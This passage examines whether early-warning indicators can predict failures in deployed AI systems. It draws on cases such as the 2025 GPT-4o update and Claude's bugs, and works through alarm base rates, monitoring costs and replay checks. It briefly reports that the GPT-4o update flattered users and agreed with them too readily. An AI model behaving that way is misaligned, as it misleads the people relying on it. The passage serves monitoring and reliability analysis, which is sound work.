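Early-warning indicators can detect an approaching failure only if the system recovers from disturbances, conditions worsen slowly and enough measurements are taken before the failure. Well-documented failures rarely meet all three requirements.

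The ageing study by Vela and colleagues comes closest to examining slow change, because its data had no sudden breaks. Performance deteriorated in 91% of the 128 combinations of model type and dataset. In some cases the error grew gradually, and in others it jumped after a long period of good performance. In still others the typical error stayed low while the gap between good and bad results widened.

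That widening gap measures how much deployments of the same age differ from one another. It resembles rising variance, but it doesn't show how much one deployment fluctuates over time. For each combination, Vela and colleagues simulated 20,000 deployments with random starting dates and measured each one's error once, at a random age. With one measurement per deployment, an analyst can't compute a trend in variance or autocorrelation. A test of early warning would have to follow each deployment day by day and compare those that broke down with those that did not. Even then, theory gives no reason to expect slowing, because these were frozen models that made separate predictions.

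The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 was a step change. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI later said that its evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, but that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the evaluations that guided the release measured excessive agreement.

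Nobody could have predicted this from fluctuations in the old version's replies, because the old version was not losing stability. The useful evidence before the release was the testers' unease about the new version. OpenAI had looked for other problems but had not checked for this one.

The faults in Claude in August and September 2025 also began in steps, although complaints about them built up gradually. Anthropic says the first reports, in early August, were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. It admits that the problems went unnoticed internally for too long (The Decoder, *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*). According to the status notice quoted in Willison (2025), the first bug lasted until 4 September, and a separate one ran from 26 August to 5 September.

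The rising complaints came from a fault that was already present, though they could look like an early warning of the worst days, around the end of August. Earlier fluctuations could not have reflected the load-balancing change of 29 August, because nobody had made it yet. But that change only made the first fault worse, so finding the fault quickly would still have prevented most of the harm.

Detecting the bug early by grading replies would have required a lot of data. Suppose 5% of replies are normally bad and every misdirected request gets a bad reply. When the bug affected 0.8% of requests, the share of bad replies would have risen to 5.76%. An operator would have had to grade about 7,400 replies for this rise to equal three standard errors. If the bug spoiled only one in ten of the misdirected replies that would otherwise have been good, the operator would have had to grade about 740,000.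 At the bug's peak, when it affected 16% of requests, about 20 replies would have been enough under the first assumption.

The start of the Covid-19 pandemic was a sudden external shock. The sepsis model's alert rate had been flat beforehand, but eight weekly averages are too few to show a trend in variance or autocorrelation. A longer record could have ruled out an existing decline but could not have given warning of the pandemic.

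None of these detector studies and incident accounts tests for critical slowing down in live production data, though companies may have run such tests privately and a published one may exist elsewhere. The term "early warning" also appears in untested proposals. Koziol's post *Early Warning Signals for Behavioural Drift in General-Purpose AI Systems* suggests watching for signs such as answers that differ between text and code or that change in meaning when the prompt stays the same. The post provides no data, and both signs could equally show that a model has already changed.

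### One correct alarm in fifteen

Suppose a company checks 1,000 systems every month, and 1% of them are about to shift. Its indicator catches 70% of those and gives a false alarm for 10% of the rest:

| | About to shift | Not about to shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7 | 99 | 106 |
| No alarm | 3 | 891 | 894 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

About one alarm in 15 is correct. The assumptions behind this figure are generous, since variance and autocorrelation did no better than guessing in the beehives. The agent monitor SAFETYDRIFT has much better published results, but if only 1% of an agent's runs ended in a violation, about one in 13 of the monitor's alarms would be correct.

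The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If each month's result were independent, a healthy system would have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In simulations by Prati and de Faria, a threshold designed for a single check produced a false alarm in 8% to 68% of runs of hundreds or thousands of checks each. Heinrichs instead sets the threshold to limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

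The alarm can still be worth having, depending on the cost of responding. Among the 106 systems that set off an alarm, the company would expect to find seven that were about to shift, compared with only one among 106 systems picked at random. If a closer look costs \$50, the company spends \$5,300 a month and breaks even if each correct alarm saves about \$760. Taking a system offline after every alarm, at a cost of \$10,000 each time, would rarely be justified because each correct alarm would have to save more than \$150,000.

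### Cheap checks after an alarm

The simplest check is to replay a fixed set of test prompts. Suppose this detects 80% of real shifts and rules out 95% of false alarms. Of the 106 alarms, about six correct and five false ones would remain.

That calculation assumes the shift has already begun. A system that is about to change may still answer the test prompts as usual, in which case the company would wrongly clear it after the replay. The company could instead use the alarm to decide which systems to test more often. Running 200 prompts a day on the 106 systems for a month takes about 640,000 replies, compared with 6 million for all 1,000 systems. The company would then detect each new shift among the 106 within about a day, if the prompts cover the affected behaviour.

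The prompts should also reach the model by the same route as users' requests. A replay on a separate test server might have missed the fault that sent some of Claude's requests to the wrong type of server. Even on the normal route, when 0.8% of requests were misdirected, a set of 100 prompts would have had only a 55% chance of including at least one, if each request was equally likely to be affected. A single odd answer would have been easy to dismiss. At the peak of 16%, about 16 of the 100 prompts would have been misdirected.

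An operator can measure recovery directly in a system that carries state, as Wissel proposed for ecosystems. She could copy an agent with memory, add 100 harmless false notes to the copy and count how many remain after a week of normal work. About 48 would remain if the agent's checks remove 10% of wrong notes a day, and about 70 if they remove 5%. Chance would typically change either count by about five, so one test could distinguish the two rates without months of data on natural fluctuations.

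The copy needs the same tasks and checks as the original, or its recovery rate is weak evidence about the live agent. The operator also needs results from the same agent when it was healthy, since some agents may always correct their notes slowly. A slow recovery shows that errors now last longer, which may be reason enough to repair the checks, but it does not show that the agent is close to a threshold.
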